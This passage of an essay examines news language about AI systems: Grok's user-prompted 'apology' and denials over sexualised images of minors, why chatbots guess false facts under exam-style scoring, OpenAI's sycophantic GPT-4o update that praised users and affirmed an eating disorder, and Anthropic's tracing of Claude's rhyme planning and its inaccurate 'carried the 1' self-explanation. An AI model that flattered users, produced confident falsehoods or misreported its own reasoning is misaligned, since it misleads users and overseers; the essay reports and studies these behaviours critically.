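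According to KnowTechie, a member of xAI's technical staff publicly acknowledged the problem and said that the team was tightening Grok's guardrails. But the same article attributes the word "lapse" to the company, when it seems to have come from the chatbot, so it is a weak source on whether xAI or Grok made a given statement. If the article is right about the employee, Grok's sentence about urgent fixes may have been partly true. That sentence was still poor evidence of a fix, because nothing in the coverage suggests that Grok had access to what xAI's engineers were doing.

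Outside counts from those days give little sign of a fix. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) counted public requests during ten minutes of the Friday on which Grok posted about urgent fixes. Users made 102 attempts to put people in bikinis, and Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more. Most of the targets were young women, so the count doesn't show whether xAI had blocked images of children by then. X announced restrictions on editing pictures of real people only in mid-January, when a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) also declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation.

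### Three headlines rewritten

The clearest example of a disputed "the model did X" sentence is The Hill's headline *Musk’s AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* (2026). The article mentions that a user had asked for the apology, which changes the story, but the headline does not. A rewrite could add this in four words, as in "At a user's request, Musk's chatbot generates apology for sexualised image of young girls".

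Reuters first ran its report under the headline *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'*, which CP24 (2026) still uses. Rewriting it takes two parts: "Grok's replies to users mention safeguard lapses; xAI sends reporters 'Legacy Media Lies'". Reuters soon replaced the headline and added its own count of requests, but the old wording remained in the web address.

The Daily Beast's headline has a different fault, because it attributes the admission to X. Bender and Inie's advice to restore people and companies as the actors would favour this form, but it is the least accurate of the three. The article quotes Grok's replies and the automatic email, but no admission by anyone at X. "Asked by a user, Grok generates text stating that it made images of minors" would be correct.

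News reports repeated the imaginary admission. Malwarebytes' *Grok apologizes for creating image of young girls in “sexualized attire”* (2026) reported as fact that xAI was reviewing the incident, but the only support it quoted was Grok's note. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Faces Criticism* went further and reported that the people behind the chatbot had issued an apology. CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* reported that Grok had "independently taken some responsibility", and quoted an official of RAINN, an organisation against sexual violence, who objected to "xAI saying" that the cases were isolated. He was right to object to the word "isolated", but it came from Grok's reply to a user's question, not from xAI.

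By then the sourcing had become circular. One of Grok's replies, quoted in Mediaite's *Musk’s Grok Says It Created Images Of ‘Minors In Minimal Clothing’*, cites reports in the *Guardian* as evidence of the lapses, while newspapers were citing Grok. People were mistaken about who had spoken, an error the experiments on trust did not test, and at least one of them had the job of holding the company to account.

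The mechanistic rewrite of "Grok apologised" loses very little of the predictive power that defenders of agentive language would ask about. We expect someone who has apologised to stop, and to accept blame when the subject comes up again, but within days Grok produced a denial and a sneer. The mechanistic description predicted Grok's behaviour better. Gizmodo's *People Spent the Holidays Asking Grok to Generate Sexual Images of Children* pointed out that a user's prompt had produced the apology, and guessed that the right prompt would also get Grok to defend the images, as the defiant note shows it could.

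*Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, by the media critic Parker Molloy, proposes a more drastic change. Her suggested headlines include "Musk's AI Company Refuses Comment After Chatbot Generates Child Abuse Images". This headline drops the apology and reports a different event, so it is not strictly a rewrite. It is probably the better headline, though, because a company's refusal to answer questions about such images is bigger news than a paragraph any user could have requested.

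A description that restores the user's prompt but stops there leaves out the companies' decisions. On 14 January, Musk wrote in a post quoted by ForkLog that Grok "does not spontaneously generate images" and does so only when users ask. This mechanistic description is accurate as far as it goes, but it mentions no one except the user. xAI had built the image generator, and X had added the editing button and let the results appear in public. Child safety groups had warned the company about precisely this use the previous August, Reuters reported. A full account of the images needs to include those decisions as well as the prompt. Two state attorneys general filed lawsuits over the decisions in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026).

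### What an apology requires

Molloy denies that Grok apologised, on the grounds that it isn't sentient, and Techdirt argues similarly that it has no sense of what is happening. But that reasoning would also rule out apologies by companies, which have no feelings either and often apologise in words that a press officer wrote without remorse. An apology still counts if someone asked for it. A boy whose mother makes him say sorry to his sister has apologised, even if poorly.

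Apologising, like promising or resigning, is something people do by speaking, but the right words aren't enough. The speaker must also accept that they did wrong, and can't dismiss it the next day without going back on what they said. Grok's note committed nobody in this way. The instance that generated it could not bind the next one, which received a different prompt and produced a defiant note. It would therefore be odd to accuse Grok of breaking its word.

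An apology also requires standing, which means the speaker must be responsible for the wrong or entitled to speak for whoever is. Grok lacked the authority to apologise for xAI. Willison (2025) had recorded an instruction, added to Grok's system prompt by the company the previous July, that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of xAI or Musk. The instruction concerned opinions, and xAI may have changed it by January, but a company would hardly give it to a spokesman. It is less clear whether Grok could apologise on its own behalf. Grok did generate the image, so it would have standing if it could be responsible for anything, but the note doesn't help to establish whether it can be.

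The people at xAI could make amends by repairing the safeguards. X could delete images and suspend accounts, as it did with the account that had asked for the picture of the girls. Grok's replies could do none of this. The closest they came was that one of them, according to CBS News, included a link to a website for reporting child sexual exploitation, which was useful to readers in the same way as a helpline poster.

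The note resembles a draft by a press officer, who might write both a contrite statement and a defiant one. Neither would be the company's position until someone in charge approved it. Grok's draft, however, went straight onto a public account that belongs to the company, and the company had used that account to apologise six months earlier.

### The apology of July 2025

In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic and pro-Nazi text on X and called itself "MechaHitler", a statement appeared on its account: "we deeply apologize for the horrific behavior that many experienced". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* attributed it to the team at xAI. *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (2025) more cautiously said that the posts "appear to be an official statement" rather than an explanation that the chatbot had generated. Even so, the article's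 opening sentence describes the chatbot as apologising and making admissions.

The word "we" doesn't settle who wrote the statement, since Grok's January reply about urgent fixes also used it. The contents are better evidence. The Post Millennial reported that the statement attributed the posts to an update in code that fed material to the bot, separate from the language model. According to the statement, outdated instructions in that code had made Grok's replies too dependent on what X users were posting, including extremist posts. The update had been active for 16 hours, and xAI had removed the faulty code. The statement refers to Grok in the third person and announces a new system prompt. xAI then published revised prompts, and The Decoder quoted from them.

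Here, most of the conditions for an apology were met. xAI ran the chatbot, so it had standing to apologise. It committed itself publicly to an explanation that critics could dispute, and The Decoder called it "a flimsy excuse". It also made changes that outsiders could partly inspect. None of this shows that anyone at xAI was sorry, but an insincere apology is still an apology, and people can hold the company to it.

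Headlines in The Post Millennial in July and The Hill in January both described Grok as apologising. The July headline can keep its verb but needs a new subject, as in "xAI apologises on Grok's account". Nobody apologised in January, so that headline needs a different verb. A rule against using "apologise" in sentences about AI would have obscured xAI's apology in July.

### Whether a chatbot can "say" or "admit" anything

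Techdirt's full title makes the much larger claim that no language model ever "admits" to anything. Molloy also rejects "says", arguing that Grok isn't capable of speech acts, the things people do by speaking. The January episode doesn't establish either claim.

The heartfelt note, the defiant one and the Jar Jar Binks version all include the claim that Grok generated the image. The defiant prompt reversed the regret and changed the claim about xAI, from reviewing the incident to having better things to do. Users could therefore easily get the opposite attitude, but the notes do not show that they could get the opposite account of the facts. The agreement between the notes is weak evidence, because users asked for the later versions in replies to the first, whose details were probably in the prompt. The flat denial on the Friday suggests that Grok's account of its own conduct could also change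 from one user to the next, though the wording of that user's message may have been leading too.

So the leading prompts are enough to discredit the apology, and the denial gives reason to distrust what Grok produced about itself that week. To extend the criticism to every language model, the critics need a general premise, and Techdirt's is that such systems only create plausible text in response to prompts. But that is true of both accurate and false replies about a refund, so it doesn't help us tell whether a reply depends on the record of what happened or on the user's tone.

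A programming agent like Codex might run a command that deletes a folder, and then, with the command and its result both in the prompt, answer a user's question about the folder by saying that it deleted it. Suppose the answer would have been different if the command had never run, and would be the same whether the user was friendly, furious or hoping for a denial. Readers of "the agent admitted deleting the folder" then learn much of what they would if the sentence were about a human technician: the folder is gone, the agent's command deleted it, and the source was in a position to know. By McCarthy's standard, that is a good part of what "admitted" needs to convey. It would not follow that the agent regretted anything or that its maker accepted blame, and a writer worried that readers would infer either could use "reported" instead.

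The verb "says" implies even less about its subject. People write that a timetable says the train leaves at nine, and readers don't assume that someone is speaking. "Grok says" misled readers because it appeared in a news story about a company's failings, where they expect the name before "says" to belong to someone answering the accusation. Writing "Grok's reply to a user states" would have prevented the misunderstanding without requiring any theory of what language models can do.

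One can test whether "admitted" fits a particular system by changing only the record, and then changing only the tone of the question. A reporter could have run the second test on Grok in a few minutes. Users had more or less run it already when they asked for the defiant note and the Jar Jar Binks version.

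## "ChatGPT made it up" and "ChatGPT flattered its users": what training rewarded

Grok apologised because a user asked it to, so the prompt explains most of that episode. The prompt explains much less when a chatbot gives a false date to someone who wanted the true one, or praises a bad business plan when its author wanted an honest opinion. The fullest explanation for these two faults is what developers rewarded in training.

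Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe asking three chatbots in May 2025 for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave the wrong title, "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", and the wrong year, 2002. DeepSeek's chatbot and Meta's Llama gave two other wrong titles, one attributed to Harvard in 2005 and the other to MIT in 2007. The researchers also asked DeepSeek's model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

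### Words for a false answer

People who dislike "made it up" have several other words to choose from, and each suggests a different story about the dissertation title.

| Word | What it suggests | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The system perceived a title that wasn't there | Producing a title from memory involves no perception |
| Confabulation | The system filled a gap in its memory and took the result for true | Doctors use the word for patients whose memory has failed, but the model may never have learned the title |
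| Bullshit | The system did not care whether the title was true | Training may have rewarded true titles |
| Fabrication | The system constructed the title, perhaps to deceive | There is usually no evidence of a purpose |
| Undesirable output | Somebody did not want the title | It leaves out that the title was false |

"Hallucination" is the established term. Kalai and colleagues use it for any plausible falsehood, though they grant that it has little in common with the human experience. The person who asked the Associated Press to ban the verb "hallucinate" called it "industry-friendly" and wrote of "fabrications" instead, according to PetaPixel. The complaint has some force, because a hallucination sounds like an illness, for which nobody is to blame. But "fabrication" also leaves out the company. In a news story it usually means deliberate faking, so it mostly shifts the blame to the machine.

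"Bullshit" is used here in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. In *On Bullshit*, he distinguished the liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, from the bullshitter, who doesn't care what the truth is. Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to chatbots in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). The term is attractive because using it doesn't require showing that the system took the title it gave to be false, which is the hardest part of showing that a chatbot lied. Whether the term fits depends on whether training rewarded answers regardless of their truth.

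### Why a guess pays

Kalai and colleagues begin with the first stage of training, on human-written text. They compare writing statements with sorting them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors, and a program that has to tell which are which. A language model can do this job if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that wrote only valid statements would therefore tend to be a good sorter as well, and where good sorting is impossible the model must write errors. Leaving out two correction terms, which are small in cases like birthdays, the researchers prove that

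rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors in sorting

Spelling follows patterns that a sorter can learn, and language models rarely misspell. Birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help anyone tell whether the next person's is 7 March. For such facts, the result implies that a model's error rate after the first stage should be at least the share of the facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

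The proof doesn't depend on the model producing one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues remark that human speakers also produce one word at a time, and that this doesn't explain their errors either. On this account, "It only predicts the next word", a familiar reply to "ChatGPT made it up", is true of the system but doesn't explain the false title.

Developers could use the later stages of training to reward "I don't know". According to Kalai and colleagues, false answers persist because the field's main tests are scored like an exam, with one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. On such a test, a model that guesses at a thousand unknown birthdays can expect about three points, while one that answers "I don't know" every time gets none.

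A penalty changes this. If the guess has probability p of being right and a wrong answer costs k points, the expected score is

p − k(1 − p)

and "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and setting k at t/(1 − t). A guess is then worth more than "I don't know" exactly when p is greater than t. (Their text gives the penalty for a threshold of 75% as 2, but the formula makes it 3.)

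| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | +0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 30% | +0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, even a wild guess has a positive expected score. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its grading scale might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details.

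OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a shorter article with the same title as the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. The usual scoring counts only correct answers, so the older model ranks higher by two points. If each wrong answer lost a point, the older model would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer one −4.

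This shows what would earn the most points, but not how much of a given model's guessing came from the scoring. A test affects a model only if developers reward the model by similar rules or choose between versions by their scores. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI, and their remedy is for the whole field to change its tests. But a company sets its own rewards, and the results for gpt-5-thinking-mini suggest that OpenAI could get a very different balance of guesses and admissions of uncertainty while most well-known tests still gave no credit for such admissions.

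Human raters may have the same effect as the tests. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models (programs that developers train to imitate raters' judgments) learn this preference. A rater who doesn't know the title of Kalai's dissertation won't know to mark down a false one, but can easily mark down "I'm not sure".

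If Kalai and colleagues are right about the grading, "bullshit" is slightly unfair in this case, because it implies indifference to truth. The exam they describe gives a point for a true answer and scores a false answer the same as a blank. A student who doesn't know the answer would much rather be right, but writes something anyway. "Guess" is the better word, and the one Kalai and colleagues use most naturally.

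"ChatGPT made it up" could become "OpenAI's model produced a false title, after training that probably favoured guessing over admitting ignorance". The rewrite adds a company and a cause, though "probably" has to stay unless OpenAI publishes what it rewarded in training. It loses little, because either sentence would lead a reader to expect equally specific falsehoods about other obscure people, and perhaps a different title on the next attempt.

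The explanation behind the rewrite still uses agentive language. Kalai and colleagues adopt Dennett's intentional stance when they describe a "test-taker" with beliefs about the right answer and work out its best response to the grading. In their account, though, training takes the place of a student's deliberation. Developers keep the parameters that lead to high scores, and this leads to guessing whether or not anything in the model represents a score.

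### Whether true and false answers differ inside the system

Bender and Inie defend the term "undesirable output" by arguing that there is "no fundamental difference" inside the system between wanted and unwanted outputs. If that were true without qualification, training could not teach a model to withhold false answers without also withholding true ones, because nothing inside the model would distinguish them.

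The firm Artificial Analysis runs a test that bears on this. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original version, which has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models can't search the web. The prompt, of which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces an example, tells them that it is better to admit not knowing than to get the answer wrong. Another model then grades each answer, and the firm calculates

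guessing rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

Artificial Analysis calls this the hallucination rate. It is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it answered wrongly, answered partly correctly or declined to answer. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The lowest rate in its running table, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is 4%, shared by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

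Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and neither gives any partly right answers. If one gives false answers to 59% of the other 400 questions and the second to 4%, they give 236 and 16 false answers respectively. A lawyer looking up cases would care much more about that difference than about most differences in vocabulary.

However, the gap is between systems, while Bender and Inie's claim is about the true and false outputs of a single system. A model could also get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. The third-lowest rate in the table, 8%, belongs to a small model, LFM3-1.7B. In the original 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a low rate (26%) but answered only 16% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 answered 39% correctly and had a rate of 81%.

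Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that Carbon, at its high setting, led all models on this test in late October. The ranking uses a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a model that declined every question would score zero. Carbon therefore did not get its low rate simply by declining questions. A model that declined at random would withhold right and wrong answers at the same rate. A model that answers many questions correctly and declines most of the others must have something in its computation that differs between the two groups before the answer appears.

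Changes between versions suggest the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that the guessing rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while the share of correct answers rose by four points. Later that month the firm compared two versions released a week apart. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) gives a fall from 60% to 54% and a gain of eight points in correct answers. If the extra caution had been blind, it should have cost right answers. The newer models may also have learned more facts, which would hide some of that cost, so the comparison is weaker evidence than Carbon's result. (The 51% and the 59% for the two versions of Astra aren't comparable, because the firm removed the easiest questions in October.)

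Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that activity inside a model carries signals about whether its answer is accurate. Anthropic's researchers traced one such signal in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found internal features (patterns of activity that respond to a particular kind of content) that are active by default and push the model towards declining a question. Other features respond to familiar names and suppress the default ones. These known-name features were active when the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, and the model named his sport. They were inactive when the question was about Michael Batkin, an invented person, and the model declined to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the known-name features during the Batkin question, the model made up a sport for him.

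The last step matters most because, as in the Othello experiment, it shows that the model used the signal. It also suggests how a false answer can arise without intervention. The model credited the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper that he did not write. The researchers suspect that his name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, although the model could not recall what he had written.

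A narrower version of Bender and Inie's claim still holds. The known-name features track familiarity rather than truth. If a model with no record of anybody's birthday guesses 365 of them, it will probably get one or two right, and it will have produced those in the same way as the wrong ones. Only someone with a register of births could tell which were right. The claim also holds for a falsehood that the training text often repeats, since the model may produce it as steadily as a fact. And it holds when the difference between a good output and a bad one depends only on the user's purpose. A novelist who needs a dissertation title for a character, for example, would be happy with the one ChatGPT gave Kalai.

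The evidence shows that answers based on something learned sometimes look different inside the system from answers based on nothing. The difference is sometimes visible from outside too. The three birthdays DeepSeek gave contradicted each other, and Kalai and colleagues note that researchers use such inconsistencies to detect invented answers. But the method has limits. In ten trials, the same model counted either two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" every time, though the word has only one.

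The guessing rates also help in choosing words. "GPT-6.2 Astra is a reckless guesser" is more informative than "GPT-6.2 Astra generates probable text", which is equally true of Carbon. "On questions it can't answer correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra gives a wrong answer 59% of the time, even when the prompt tells it that declining is better" is more informative than either. It uses no mental verb, and it also shows that an instruction in the prompt does not easily undo the effects of training.

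### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Exam-style grading at least rewards true answers. In spring 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to whether users liked the reply, a reward much less closely tied to truth.

Over 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version praised and agreed with users so much that many people found it absurd and some found it alarming. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells an example from Bloomberg in which a user, pretending to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT's reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

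OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and calls the resulting replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), appeared on 2 May and explains the training. OpenAI rates a model's replies by several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and the weights it gives these signals shape the model. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believed that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

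A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose training scores each reply to a weak business plan by

reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

where w is the weight on users' approval. The numbers here are invented. A candid reply scores 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for approval, and a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If w is 0.2, the candid reply earns 0.80 and the flattering one 0.58. If w is 0.5, the candid reply earns 0.65 and the flattering one 0.70, and training will make flattery more likely. The order changes at a weight of about 0.44. The quality score works as well as it ever did, and nobody at the company needs to have wanted flattery.

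OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment and says each change "may have played a part". It doesn't report training a version without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery went away, and it doesn't publish the weights. Still, the account is credible on the main point because it reflects badly on the company and the mechanism is simple.

The reward explains why the model behaved as it did, but not why OpenAI released it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* conflates these questions when it attributes the behaviour itself to lapses in quality control. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's published guidelines for its models discourage it, but the pre-launch checks included no test for it. The automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who were given the update seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend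 time talking to each new version, were worried about a change in tone and style, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

The company then chose its numbers over its testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025) considered it the biggest mistake in the affair. The trial with users was also badly suited to catching this fault. Among other things, it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of approval that OpenAI had just added to the reward. A model that training had pushed towards pleasing users in the moment was likely to do well on it.

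By Sunday 27 April OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch.

### "ChatGPT flattered its users", rewritten

With the company's decisions restored, the sentence could read: "OpenAI added users' ratings to the reward for GPT-4o, released the result although some testers thought it slightly off, and withdrew it within days because its replies contained too much praise and agreement." This helps readers who want to know whom to hold responsible. It also makes clear that the behaviour belonged to one version of a model, whereas "ChatGPT flattered its users" suggests one character with a settled habit. Users who asked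 for an opinion on 23 April or 30 April did not get their answers from that version. OpenAI's release history is therefore the best guide to who would have met the problem.

The rewrite is a poorer guide to what the faulty version would have told a new user. OpenAI's staff knew the training history in far more detail than the rewrite gives, but they expected the update to be "fairly subtle", and their tests didn't change that expectation. Adding thumbs-up ratings to the reward might have produced shorter replies, more jokes or more confident advice, depending on what users liked. The testers who suspected a problem had noticed it by talking to the model.

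From the word "flattered", a reader could predict, for instance, that the model would praise a new user's bad poem, but the model's behaviour was broader than that. OpenAI's list includes confirming users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them into impulsive actions. If a user says that her friends have all turned against her, and the chatbot replies that she is right to cut them off, it has not paid her a compliment. The definition in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, that a sycophantic model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval, covers these cases better. OpenAI likewise wrote that the update "aimed to please the user". Both descriptions are agentive, and both would have led a reader to expect the encouragement of anger as well as the praise.

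The rewrite gives the same prediction without a mental verb if we add that "the model's replies had shifted towards whatever the user was likely to approve of at that moment". But to apply this to a new user, we have to work out which reply someone who wrote that message would approve of, and that still means taking the intentional stance, as it did with Dennett's "whatnots".

The training history does explain the model's lack of foresight better than the agentive descriptions do. A person who wanted only approval would foresee that people resent a flatterer once they notice the flattery. The thumbs buttons recorded what users thought of a single reply, so there was no strong reason to expect training to produce such foresight. Anyone who knew this could have predicted that the model would please people one message at a time until they complained, which is roughly what happened.

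"Flattered" also implies insincerity, as does OpenAI's "disingenuous". A flatterer praises a plan to its author and rates it lower elsewhere. One could test for this by giving the model the same business plan many times, sometimes as the user's own work and sometimes as a stranger's or a rival's. If the praise disappeared when the plan belonged to someone else, "flattered" would fairly describe what the replies depended on. If the model praised every plan regardless of whose it was, it would be closer to a bad judge than a flatterer. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports such a comparison, so "overpraised" is the safer verb.

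## "Claude planned its rhyme": what the internal computation shows

OpenAI explained the flattery by how it had trained GPT-4o and published nothing about the model's internal computation. Training history is less useful for judging whether a chatbot planned something. A model that learned to write good verse in training could produce the same couplet by selecting a rhyme only when it reaches the last word of a line, or by selecting that word first and writing the line towards it.

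In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic examined the internal computation of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku to find out whether it planned its rhymes or improvised them. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected to find improvisation, but concluded that the model had planned "rabbit" before it began the second line. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reported that Claude had planned the sentence with the word "in mind".

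### How to trace a feature and change it

A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and between layers its state is a long list of numbers. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each plays a part in many unrelated computations. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate parts of the model with units that are easier to read. In the simple version that Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*,

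z = f(W₁h + b₁)

output ≈ W₂z + b₂

h is the list of numbers going into part of a layer, f is a fixed function, and training sets the W's and b's. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature. Training keeps most of these entries at zero, so only a few features are active at once. To label a feature, a researcher reads the passages that activate it most. If nearly all of them mention rabbits, the researcher calls it a "rabbit" feature.

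Lindsey and colleagues trained a more elaborate transcoder with 30 million features and substituted it for the corresponding parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a given prompt, they could then calculate how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others and the output. They removed the unimportant features, grouped similar ones by hand, and drew a diagram of the rest.

The diagram describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers changed features in the original and checked whether the output changed as the diagram predicted. Their introductory example is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these promoted "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California,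 the model produced "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised "Austin" as the word to give after "Dallas" would not have done that. (The diagram also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use the shortcut as well.)

### The couplet

In the couplet, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break after "grab it", before the model had produced a word of the second line.

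The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break. The model now tended to end the line with "habit", and the words before it changed to suit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The researchers also traced the word "like" in the original line to the "rabbit" features, which had promoted features for comparisons that are active before phrases such as "like a". So the features for the last word of the line had influenced a word that came before it.

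In a harder test, the researchers injected features for words that the model would not have chosen. They injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended its line with the injected word. For example, the model had originally followed the first line "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

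In the carrot poem, the researchers also tried the same swap at each token in turn, and it had an effect only at the line break. If it had worked only immediately before the last word, improvisation would have explained the result equally well.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, either the transcoder had no feature for the word or the model did not plan. Across all the prompts they tried, the method gave them satisfying insight about a quarter of the time, and the cases they published are the successes. They call these cases existence proofs, or evidence that a mechanism operates in some contexts. The claim "Claude planned this rhyme" therefore has good support. Anthropic's public summary used a broader heading, "Does Claude plan its rhymes?", and the evidence for answering yes comes from one version of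 Claude and about half of the poems investigated.

### What "planned" adds

A mechanistic rewrite of "Claude planned its rhyme" could be: "Before Claude 3.5 Haiku produced the second line, features for 'rabbit' and 'habit' were active, and the 'rabbit' features influenced the words leading up to the rhyme." This loses very little and is more exact than the original. "The model produced a likely sequence of words" loses the discovery, because it would be just as true if the model had selected "rabbit" only on reaching the end of the line.

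The "green" feature was active on the word "green" in many kinds of contexts, including misspellings, so nothing about the feature itself marks it as a plan. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found that the features for planned words in other models seem simply to represent those words. "Planned" describes what the feature did in this poem, where it fixed an ending in advance and the model then produced words that led there. The verb is a convenient summary of several experiments, but it also leads readers to expect other things that people do when they plan.

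| What a person planning a rhyme may do | Evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|
| Have an ending ready before starting the line | Found in about half of the poems |
| Consider several endings | "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active, but the study doesn't show the model weighing their merits |
| Choose earlier words to suit the ending | Found for "like" and for the structure of whole lines |
| Find another way to the ending if the first is blocked | Not reported |
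| Give up an ending that doesn't work | No sign of it |
| Describe the plan accurately | Not tested on the poem |

The experiment with injected words is relevant to whether the model gives up a bad ending. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", and a poet who had somehow got the word into her head would notice this and drop it. The model instead wrote a sensible line that ended with "green". The intervention may have been strong enough to override some check on the rhyme, but the study gives no evidence that such a check exists.

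For a news report, "Claude had a rhyme ready before it began the line" would be a good compromise. It keeps the model as the doer and adds nothing to what the experiment found. Time's phrase "in mind" suggests that Claude was aware of the word, which nobody tested.

### "Carried the 1"

Asking Claude whether it plans wouldn't help, and another experiment by Lindsey and colleagues shows why. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59. Two computations run in parallel. One uses features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to estimate that the sum is near 92. The other uses a memorised table for single digits, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

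When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it said it added the ones, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. So the agentive sentence "Claude carried the one" is false, even though it comes from Claude's own explanation.

"Claude added the numbers" is still true, because "added" requires only that the system reliably turns two numbers into their sum. "Carried" describes an intermediate step, and the answer doesn't show whether that step took place. Even a mistake might not show it, since a pupil who forgets to carry gets 85, but so would a model whose estimate of the sum's size was a little too low.

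Lindsey and colleagues attribute the false report to the model having learned to do sums and to explain them through separate processes. It learned to explain them by imitating its training text, where people describe the method they were taught at school, but it learned a different method for doing them. "Gave the textbook method" is therefore an accurate description. "Lied" would be wrong, since nothing suggests that the model had a correct account available and gave another, and "explained how it got the answer" would be wrong because the model didn't use the method it described.

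### Planning in other models

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude, as Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?*, because the model is proprietary and the method is complicated. They tried a simpler method on 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. To move a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its internal state at the end of many lines with each rhyme and added the difference to its state at the end of a new first line:

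new state = old state + 1.5 × (average for new rhyme − average for old rhyme)

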